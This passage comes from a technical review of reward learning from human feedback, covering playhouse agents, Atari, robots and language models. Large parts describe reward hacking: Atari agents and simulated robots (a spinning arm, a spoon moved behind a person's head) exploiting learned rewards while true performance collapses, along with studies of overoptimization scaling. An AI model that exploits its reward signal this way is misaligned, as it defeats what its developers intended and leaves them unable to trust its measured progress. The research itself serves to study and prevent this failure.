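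Raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. The recordings total about 30,000 hours, although raters could skim them. Most episodes had only one rater. Some recordings showed a person in the agent's role, and in others a second person took control whenever the agent failed, so the reward model's training data also included good behaviour and corrected mistakes.

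### From marks to a reward

The reward model assigns a utility $U_t$ to everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$. For any two times $t_1 < t_2$ in the same episode, the loss depends on the marks between them:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}) & \text{if all are positive} \\ -\log \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}) & \text{if all are negative} \\ C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are none} \end{cases}$$

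The first two lines are the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to two moments of one episode instead of two trajectories. The third line, weighted by the constant $C$, keeps the utility steady when nothing noteworthy happens. Training skips any pair of moments with mixed marks between them.

The team started the reward model from a copy of the imitation agent and trained it further. For about a third of the episodes, it also created artificial failures by replacing the instruction or the agent's answer with one from another episode. Replacing the instruction works because even skilful behaviour is usually wrong for a different instruction.

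The reward for each step is the change in utility, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate utilities cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (U_1 - U_0) + (U_2 - U_1) + \dots + (U_T - U_{T-1}) = U_T - U_0$$

An agent that picks up the duck and drops it again gains some reward and then loses the same amount, so it gains nothing by repeating the action. In training, the team discounted rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, so the gain and loss don't cancel exactly, but repetition still yields less reward than keeping the duck. If holding the duck adds 1 to the utility, an agent that alternates between picking it up and dropping it every ten steps receives $1 - 0.96^{10} + 0.96^{20} - \dots$, or about 0.60 in total. An agent that picks it up once and keeps it receives 1.

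The team also tried a reward model that predicted the marks themselves and gave the agent a reward of 1 for a positive mark and −1 for a negative one. This improved on imitation but did significantly worse than the utility model. One possible reason is that predicted marks needn't cancel when the agent undoes its own progress.

When raters mark single moments, no label directly indicates whether the agent ended up better off after both progress and a mistake. If it knocks over a lamp on the way to putting the duck on the shelf, for example, training skips every pair of moments that spans both events. Each mark also counts equally, however important the event. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may focus on what is easy to judge at the time. An agent could then avoid an action that raters often mark as a step backwards, even when it is the only way to reach a later goal.

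### How people rated the trained agent

During reinforcement learning, the team recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed everything the setter had said and done, while the agent acted freely. The agent also kept imitating human play. The replayed setter couldn't react to the agent, so the agent couldn't practise asking for clarification.

In a scripted test that asked the agent to put one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, which had stopped improving with more imitation. It also did better than the imitation agent on the other five scripted tests, and better than an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

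Tests with human judges gave similar results. The team took 162 scenarios from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent, and each agent attempted every scenario ten times. People judged the agent trained on human feedback successful significantly more often than the imitation agent, and it also finished faster. In live five-minute sessions, which averaged 3.5 instructions, the agent trained on human feedback succeeded 89% of the time. The paper reports this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people in the agent's role succeeded about 96% of the time.

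The team also trained an agent on the coded rewards from the six scripted tests. It did well on those tests but poorly in the 162 scenarios. This is evidence that human judgement trains agents better than scripted rewards do when people can ask for anything. But the coded rewards covered only six narrow tasks with artificial instructions, whereas the marks covered whatever setters had thought of. The agent trained on marks therefore practised a wider range of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

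Human feedback improved the agent's answers to questions less than its movement and handling of objects.

### People compared with a coded rule in Atari

Atari games have an official score against which people's labels can be checked, but the playhouse does not. Ibarz and colleagues, who combined demonstrations with comparisons, used human contractors instead of the coded rule in some of their experiments. The contractors, who had no experience of reinforcement learning, saw pairs of 1.7-second clips and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. At 750 labels an hour, the full budget of 6,800 takes about nine hours.

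In most games, agents trained on human labels scored about as well as those trained on the rule's labels. They did better in *Beamrider* but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Random mistakes explain only part of this. Contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When the team added errors to the rule's labels at similar rates, scores fell little in most games but substantially in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

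A bigger problem was that contractors rewarded behaviour they expected to lead to success. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

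Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but this led the agent to repeat the same fruitless movement to collect the reward again, a problem Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". Rewarding changes in utility, as in the playhouse, would prevent this, because going back would subtract as much reward as going forward had added.

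Encouraging partial progress can help. It probably explains the better result in *Beamrider*, and in 2017 it helped Christiano and colleagues' agent learn to pass cars in *Enduro*. It seems to work when the encouraged behaviour leads to real success before the agent settles into repeating that behaviour.

The comparison with the coded rule has two weaknesses. The learned rewards could be examined for only one human-labelled run, compared with three for the rule. Human labels also arrived about every 12 rounds of training, whereas the rule labelled clips after every round, so the delay may have caused some of the difference. Separately, the game's score need not match what the contractors wanted. They could reasonably dislike deaths that lose no points, but they would hardly want a character that does nothing.

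Even accurate comparisons convey the size of a difference poorly. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn how far apart two clips are only if other comparisons link them through clips of intermediate value. In *Seaquest*, comparisons didn't convey how much more the player earns by rescuing divers than by shooting enemies. In *Q\*bert*, human labels on short clips didn't reflect whether the character had covered one tile or two, although the learned reward still followed the score over longer stretches.

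### The reward collected or the quality of the decisions

Most reward models are trained on the assumption that people prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward. On that assumption, the contractors were wrong to prefer a clip because the agent seemed likely to do well afterwards. Knox and colleagues argue that the assumption is wrong and that people judge clips by how good the agent's decisions were.

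Suppose a character is ten steps from its goal and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips collect a reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose either clip half the time. The alternative compares their regret, or shortfall from the best possible decisions, which in a world without luck is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

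where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. Here $V^*$ is −10 at the start. It is −8 after two steps towards the goal and −12 after two steps away. The first clip therefore has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$, and the second has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. If people choose according to regret, they prefer the first clip $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, of the time.

Knox and colleagues also give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids crashing but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

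The team tested the idea by collecting human preferences in a grid world, a simple environment in which a character moves between squares. Regret predicted people's choices better than collected reward did, and rewards learned by assuming that people choose by regret led to policies that served their goals better. The task involved no chance, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge a good decision that turns out badly.

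Knox and colleagues also prove that even if people did judge by collected reward, unlimited comparisons could fail to reveal what they want. This can happen in tasks whose length can vary. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one people prefer. But if this changes the reward for each step from -1 to 1, the best behaviour changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it.

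*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of fitting the usual model to comparisons that actually reflect people's judgements of decisions. The network would then learn to score each action by how far it falls short of the best one. Maximising an exact version of these scores would still lead the agent to the best actions. But comparing equally long clips doesn't determine which score counts as zero, and if the network set all the scores too high, the agent could earn more by walking back and forth than by finishing.

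People's judgements reflect regret only if they can recognise a good decision, which novices often can't. Where luck matters, they must also prefer a sensible choice that failed to a foolish one that succeeded. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the labelling tool can influence which they judge. Instructions alone may not be enough, since the Atari contractors rewarded promising behaviour even though their task was to judge the visible outcome.

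The two models make the same predictions if both attempts start in the same state, run to the end and involve no luck. So for a short task such as the run to a pad, developers can avoid most of the dispute by showing people whole attempts from the same starting point. Short clips take less time to watch and tie the label to fewer actions, but the viewer has to guess what would have happened next. Marks within an episode make more sense when attempts are long and differ widely. They would also distinguish the two paths in the example, because a rater would mark one as progress and the other as a step backwards.

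### One verdict or several

Two whole attempts can still be hard to compare if each is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot serving toast. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast.

Their annotators watch both attempts and choose a winner separately for each of several qualities, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. One reward model scores an attempt on any quality described in words. If $\tau_k^+$ beats $\tau_k^-$ on quality $l_k$, the loss for the pair is

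$$-\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_k^+ \mid l_k) - r(\tau_k^- \mid l_k)\big)$$

The policy then imitates all the attempts, good and bad, and receives each attempt's scores as text. When the robot runs, developers supply high scores for the qualities they want. The scores resemble the "positive" label Physical Intelligence gave its robots, but each quality has its own number.

The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task and method. The team trained the same kind of policy on overall verdicts as on separate verdicts. They collected about as many overall verdicts as separate ones, except for the shorts task, where collecting that many would have taken too long.

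| Task | Imitation, including successful practice | One overall verdict | Separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Serving toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task exaggerates the method's advantage, since a single overall score doesn't indicate which of three bowls the policy should use. Without that task, separate verdicts still average 73%, compared with 39% for overall verdicts. On the toast task, the policy trained on overall verdicts did worse than the one trained by imitation.

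Keeping the scores separate when training the policy also mattered. In a simulated sorting task, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. Averaging the same scores into one number and using it to weight imitation succeeded only 18% of the time, although this also changed how the policy learned. A policy trained on overall verdicts reached 79% on that task, too close to 84% to show a real difference, so the evidence for separate verdicts comes mainly from the real robot.

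Annotators were about 1.85 times faster per label when they gave separate verdicts, because they could give several after watching a pair once. Giving five labels per pair would still take roughly 2.7 times as long as giving one overall verdict.

Despite the method's name, annotators chose their own qualities in only one of the four real tasks, making toast, where they used 41 different descriptions. The team supplied a list for the other three. The results are therefore stronger evidence for asking people to judge each quality separately than for letting them choose the qualities. Annotators' standards also changed during training. While the robot was still learning to fold shorts, they focused on whether each fold had happened, but later they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

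### Taking over the controls

An operator who takes over from a robot also expresses a preference. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator watches a robot arm practise and takes control when it is about to go wrong. Each moment of control produces a pair of actions from the same state, in which the operator's action $a_p$ is preferred to the action $a_w$ that the robot had proposed. The robot never carries out $a_w$, so the operator judges the decision before its outcome, as Knox and colleagues' model assumes.

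For the policy's current action $a$ in state $s$, the preference loss is

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\|a - a_p\| - \|a - a_w\|\big)$$

The bracket reaches its minimum when the robot copies the operator, and stays there for any action further from $a_w$ in the same direction. A takeover therefore serves partly as a direction rather than an exact movement to copy. The weight $\beta(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher where the operator's action is expected to bring more future reward than the robot's own, so the operator's influence fades as the robot improves. The robot also learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects success.

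Mo and colleagues tested the trained robots without an operator. The robots succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best competing method, which combined imitation of the operator's actions with reinforcement learning, scored 100%, 46% and 66%, so the new method was clearly better only at pushing the ball.

But the method's success rate fell less than its rival's when the operator's help was imprecise. In another version of the sandbag task, the operator only moved the robot away from danger, without steering it towards the goal. The method's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while the rival's fell from 66% to 30%. This is consistent with the method's loss, which doesn't require the robot to match the operator exactly.

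Takeovers alone didn't convey the whole task. The robot learned from them to approach the bell from above, since a sideways approach could knock it over. But without reinforcement learning on the success reward, it pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts. Takeovers also require an operator to watch the robot practise, whereas people can compare recordings whenever they like.

### Ranking several attempts at once

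When people do compare whole rollouts, ranking several at once can save them time. A ranking of $K$ rollouts gives at most $\log_2(K!)/K$ bits per rollout. For five rollouts, this is a little under three times the maximum for a pair, less than the fourfold gain that Jelley and colleagues estimate.

| Rollouts ranked together | Implied comparisons per rollout | Most information per rollout | Gain over a pair |
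|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 bits | none |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.86 bits | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.15 bits | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.38 bits | 2.8 times |
| 9 | 4.0 | 2.05 bits | 4.1 times |

A person would have to rank nine rollouts at once to get the fourfold gain. That gain could disappear if people made many more errors in a longer ranking, because a comparison that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits instead of 1.

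Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested whether longer rankings train better agents, though without human judges. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked single images from a simulated robot's attempts by how close the robot was to finishing. The reward model learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item:

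$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(\tau_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(\tau_j)}}$$

With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With three items whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the correct order has a probability of $0.67 \times 0.73$, or about 49%.

The judge answered four queries per round of training, however many images each query contained. Averaged over three tasks, agents succeeded 55% of the time when the judge compared pairs of images, and 45%, 58% and 54% when it ranked three, four and five. A ranking of five can contain almost seven times as much information as a single comparison, but here it didn't reliably produce better agents. Results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

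Katkuri and colleagues also split each ranking into its implied pairs and trained on those with the Bradley–Terry loss. This gave average success rates of 54%, 60% and 48%. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference between the two ways of using a ranking.

These results may not carry over to people. A vision-language model doesn't get tired, and it received all the images at once. OpenAI's contractors could reread the answers they ranked for InstructGPT, but someone ranking five game attempts has to remember each one or watch it again, which uses up some of the time ranking was meant to save.

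## Does the learned reward hold up while the agent trains against it?

Even if people's comparisons express exactly what they want, a reward model only approximates their judgement, and it learns from an earlier agent's rollouts. As reinforcement learning changes the agent, its rollouts become unlike any that people compared. If the reward model scores some bad behaviour highly, training makes that behaviour more common, which is called reward hacking. The final *Bleeding Edge* agents avoided this and reached the chosen pads. Reward hacking did occur in Atari games and on simulated robots, although the reward models had looked accurate. Christiano and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that learned rewards led to unintended behaviour in Atari games.

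### How a rare error takes over

Suppose 30% of an agent's rollouts succeed, 69.9% fail in ordinary ways, and 0.1% fail but contain an odd movement. The true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for any failure. The reward model scores successes and ordinary failures correctly but gives the odd failures 2, so it wrongly ranks them above successes. Only $2 \times 0.001 \times 0.3$, or 0.06%, of random pairs contain one odd failure and one success, so a test on the agent's own rollouts would reveal almost no mistakes.

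Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ ideally multiplies each rollout's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, as in the derivation of DPO. The table shows the effect in this example.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | True success rate | Odd rollouts | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.5% | 0.55 |
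| 0.5 | 75% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 82% | 15% | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1.99 |

Training works well at first, because successes are common and the reward model scores them correctly. With the weakest penalty, the predicted reward is the highest in the table, but the agent almost never succeeds.

A short argument relates the reward model's error to the performance it can cost. If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every possible trajectory, the policy that is best by the learned reward is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the truly best one. The model can overrate the first policy by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the second by $\varepsilon$. But developers can't measure the error on every possible trajectory. They can only estimate its average over the old agent's rollouts, and the average for the new agent obeys a much weaker bound:

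$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat r - r|\big] \;\le\; \max_\tau \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} \;\times\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[|\hat r - r|\big]$$

The first factor on the right is the largest multiple by which any trajectory's probability increases. In the example, the average error before training is $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training makes the odd rollouts 987 times as common and raises the average error to 1.97.

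A better reward model makes such errors rarer, but no imperfect one is completely safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a theorem that Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. They call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent can adopt any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one is constant or both rank all policies identically. The theorem shows that harmful policy changes exist, but not how likely training is to find them.

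### Frozen reward models in Atari

In most of their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. To test whether the reward models were reliable on their own, they froze the one from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage, because its reward model had already learned from all the comparisons.

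The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

Each of these reward models had just trained a successful agent. Whenever that agent exploited an error in the reward model, the behaviour would soon appear in the clips selected for comparison, and the new labels would correct the model. The finished model had therefore probably been corrected only for the errors the first agent found, and a new agent could find others.

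Ibarz and colleagues trace some of the errors to timing. The learned reward generally followed the game's score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. For example, if a model gives some reward for approaching a valuable object as well as for taking it, an agent might collect more reward by approaching it repeatedly.

Agents that trained with fresh labels sometimes exploited errors too. Their scores dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Their graphs of the collapse show one run per game, so the graphs are better evidence that a collapse can happen than of how often it does.

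### The starting point instead of the pad

In *Bleeding Edge*, the baseline reward models that Jelley and colleagues built on random projections failed before any reinforcement learning began. When the right pad was the goal, adding comparisons made the models less accurate, until they agreed with the coded rule on only about 20% of held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The team suggests that the models learned the wrong cue. The fine-tuned agent began 84% of its successful runs to the right pad at the bottom-left starting point, so a model could learn to prefer short runs from that point without learning anything about the pad.

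This can't be the whole explanation, because the held-out rollouts came from the same agent and had the same imbalance. By a rough calculation, a model that preferred the bottom-left starting point and ordered all other pairs at random would be right about two-thirds of the time. Something else must have reversed the ranking, and the paper doesn't identify it.

The more accurate reward models, those built on the agent, could have relied on the same false cue without anyone noticing. Only 1% of the successful runs to the right pad began on the right side of the island, about four of the 1,400 held-out rollouts, so a reward model could misjudge all four and still appear almost perfect. The best evidence that these models had learned the right goal is that the final agents reached the right pad in nearly every episode, including those that began on the right. The agents couldn't have learned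 to do this from a reward that depended only on the starting point.

### False cues that pass the test

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that did well on held-out comparisons but produced bad agents when used for training. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they took 324 trajectories from expert agents, with anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions replaced by random ones. They compared every pair using a coded rule based on the true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task.

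| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad agent than for the good one. The problem was therefore the learned reward, not a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize it.

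In the feeding robot's training data, for example, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward the direction instead of the distance. Both cues work equally well in front of the face, but rewarding direction also rewards moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the trained arm just spun very fast.

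Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the position of the spoon was relevant but the reward model used it wrongly. Hiding relevant information from the reward model did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without observing the food. Reward models that learn from camera images risk the same problem whenever something important is out of view.

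Reward models with better test results didn't reliably produce better agents. With noisy labels, reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Tien and colleagues also compared a larger and a smaller reward network using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the kind of data used to train the reward model (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour that the agents learned (0.71 against 0.60).

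These experiments test the reward model more severely than the full pipeline does. Their agents learned from scratch, so they necessarily behaved in many ways unlike the experts' trajectories. In the pipeline, reinforcement learning starts with the agent that produced the rollouts for comparison.

### How far an agent can train before it gets worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true performance rises and then falls in language models. Having people judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the larger model gave those policies.

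The team measured how far a policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The gain in true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The slope of this curve is $a - b - b\log d$, which is zero at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

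With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2.7$, with a gain of 1.36. By $d = 7.4$ the gain has fallen to zero, and further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so policies trained against them could train for longer and reach a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models did little better than guessing. *Bleeding Edge* needed only 100, presumably because it is much easier to tell one pad from another than to judge answers to all kinds of requests. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites evidence that more capable agents of other kinds often exploit a badly specified reward more, so testing two sizes of language model can't settle whether more capable policies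 exploit the reward more.

The formula describes a pattern in the measurements and has not been proved. It can't be right close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues also left out the gap between people's labels and what those people want, because the labels in their experiments were correct by definition.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's choices between answers. Overoptimization therefore still occurs when the agent trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

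Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the theory. In their model of the problem, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, $K$ is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If every response is relevant, 100 comparisons can support a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$, and 500,000 can support at most $5.3\sigma$, so 5,000 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 60%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Slower growth leaves some of the information in the comparisons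 unused, while faster growth may let the policy start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

The theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one response doesn't help predict the reward of another. A reward model for a game can generalise from one run to similar runs, so the theorem's exact limits don't apply. In tests with language models and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were consistent and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. In several cases, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and used no human labels.

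Researchers have also begun to use reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make such a model harder to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several evaluations that separate a reward model's accuracy from the performance of the policy trained on it. This distinction matters just as much when developers use a general model such as Gemini to judge their agents.

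### KL penalties and small updates

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, which limits how far the agent moves from its starting policy, limited the damage no better than stopping training early. Policies that had moved the same distance had the same true reward with or without the penalty, although the penalty raised the predicted reward. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, a developer can't tell when to stop from the predicted reward, which keeps rising, and has to check the agent's real performance during training.

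Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, which made things worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the data used for the reward model from the behaviour of an agent trained on it, used the classifier to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. The penalty did not help at any of the four strengths they tried, apparently because the agent also exploited errors in the classifier. The usual KL penalty doesn't have this weakness because it compares the known action probabilities of two policies.

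Jelley and colleagues say they didn't need a KL penalty because they trained only about 1% of the agent's parameters. This explanation is untested, since they didn't report training the whole network for comparison. Training so few parameters can still change behaviour substantially, as this agent went from reaching the left pad in about 31% of episodes to reaching it consistently.

The agent's high starting success rate may have protected it more. Suppose training had removed all the rollouts that didn't reach the left pad and kept the mix of those that did. No rollout would then have become more than $1/0.31$, or 3.2, times as likely, so by the earlier bound the reward model's average error could at most have roughly tripled. To succeed every time, an agent that starts with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has to make some rollouts at least 10,000 times as likely. So besides providing successes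 to reinforce, imitation keeps the wanted behaviour close to the rollouts the reward model learned from.

The right pad was a harder case because the fine-tuned agent reached it in only about 0.6% of attempts from the right-hand starting points. Training had to make some of those successful rollouts more than 160 times as likely. The reward model remained reliable there, which suggests that it generalised well rather than working only close to its training data.

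### New comparisons on new behaviour

If the agent has moved away from the rollouts that people compared, developers can have people compare its new ones. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer divides training into $k$ rounds, retrains the reward model before each one, and lets the policy move a distance of $d/k$ per round. The total gain is then

$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

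The extra gain from using $k$ rounds instead of one is $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, so each further round adds less. Gao and colleagues derived these diminishing gains by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They didn't test the calculation, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents the diminishing gains as a result of their analysis.

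Repeated labelling has had mixed results in experiments on agents. It prevented lasting reward hacking in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds, adding comparisons of ten new rollouts each time, but their agents still performed poorly even though the reward model's test error stayed very low. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, but it shows that new labels don't always correct a false cue.

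DeepMind's playhouse experiments give the most encouraging result with human judgements. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a reward model as useful only near the current policy, so people must keep annotating during training. Abramson and colleagues tested this approach on one kind of task, building a tower. People made up their own versions, asking for a tower made of particular objects or built in a particular place.

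In the first round, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent and used raters' marks on them to train a reward model and then a new agent. It then collected 66,000 episodes with this new agent, trained a new reward model on both sets of episodes, and trained another agent. Both times, the reward model and the new agent started as copies of the imitation agent. Human judges rated each new agent as more successful than the one before, and the second new agent scored higher than people did on the same tower-building tests.

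People judged the final behaviour, so the improvement can't be an illusion created by the reward model. But the second reward model had learned from more than twice as many episodes as the first, and the team didn't train one on 121,000 episodes from the imitation agent alone. Some of the gain may have come from more data rather than newer data. The episodes also took a lot of labour, since at five minutes each they add up to about 10,000 hours of interaction for a single kind of task, not counting the time spent marking them.

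## Do a separate reward model and fresh rollouts add anything?

A reward model takes extra training, and the agent may learn to exploit its errors. Training against it also requires fresh rollouts, which DPO in its basic form doesn't need. Yet the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why these extra steps still produce better results for language models.

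The puzzle comes from the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory which says that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. The rule still applies when fresh samples are used, because the reward model labels them and its labels depend only on the original comparisons.

### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

Training directly on comparisons uses the policy itself as a scoring function. If the reference policy is left out for now, the score of a trajectory is its log-probability:

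$$r_\pi(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The longer route fits a separate reward $\hat r$ with the same Bradley–Terry loss. It then looks for the policy that maximises the reward plus the entropy $H(\pi)$, a bonus for varied behaviour that stands in for the KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues prove that

$$\hat\pi_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big] + H(\pi)$$

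if training always finds the best solution and the reward network can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy network.

Both routes start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The reward $\hat r(\tau)$ therefore equals the log-probability of $\tau$ under $\hat\pi_{\text{direct}}$. With the entropy bonus, the best policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(\tau)}$. Since $e^{\hat r(\tau)}$ is the trajectory's probability under $\hat\pi_{\text{direct}}$, the best policy is $\hat\pi_{\text{direct}}$ itself, and reinforcement learning would not change it.

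Suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right, and people prefer left 73% of the time. The fitted reward for left is 1 higher than for right, so reinforcement learning makes left $e$ times as likely as right, which means the agent chooses left 73% of the time. Direct training also gives 73%, because that probability best predicts people's choices.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference policy, provided the network can represent the best policies. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which trajectories they cover.

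### Summaries that contradict the theorem

The team tested this on summaries of forum posts, using the open Pythia language models and about 93,000 human comparisons. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model had just one extra layer, to produce its score.

For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The best and worst became a new pair, and the team trained the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss. Offline training used the same loss, settings and number of updates on the human comparisons, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o then judged the results against summaries written by people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

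| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Imitation, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2% | – |
| Imitation, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Imitation, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

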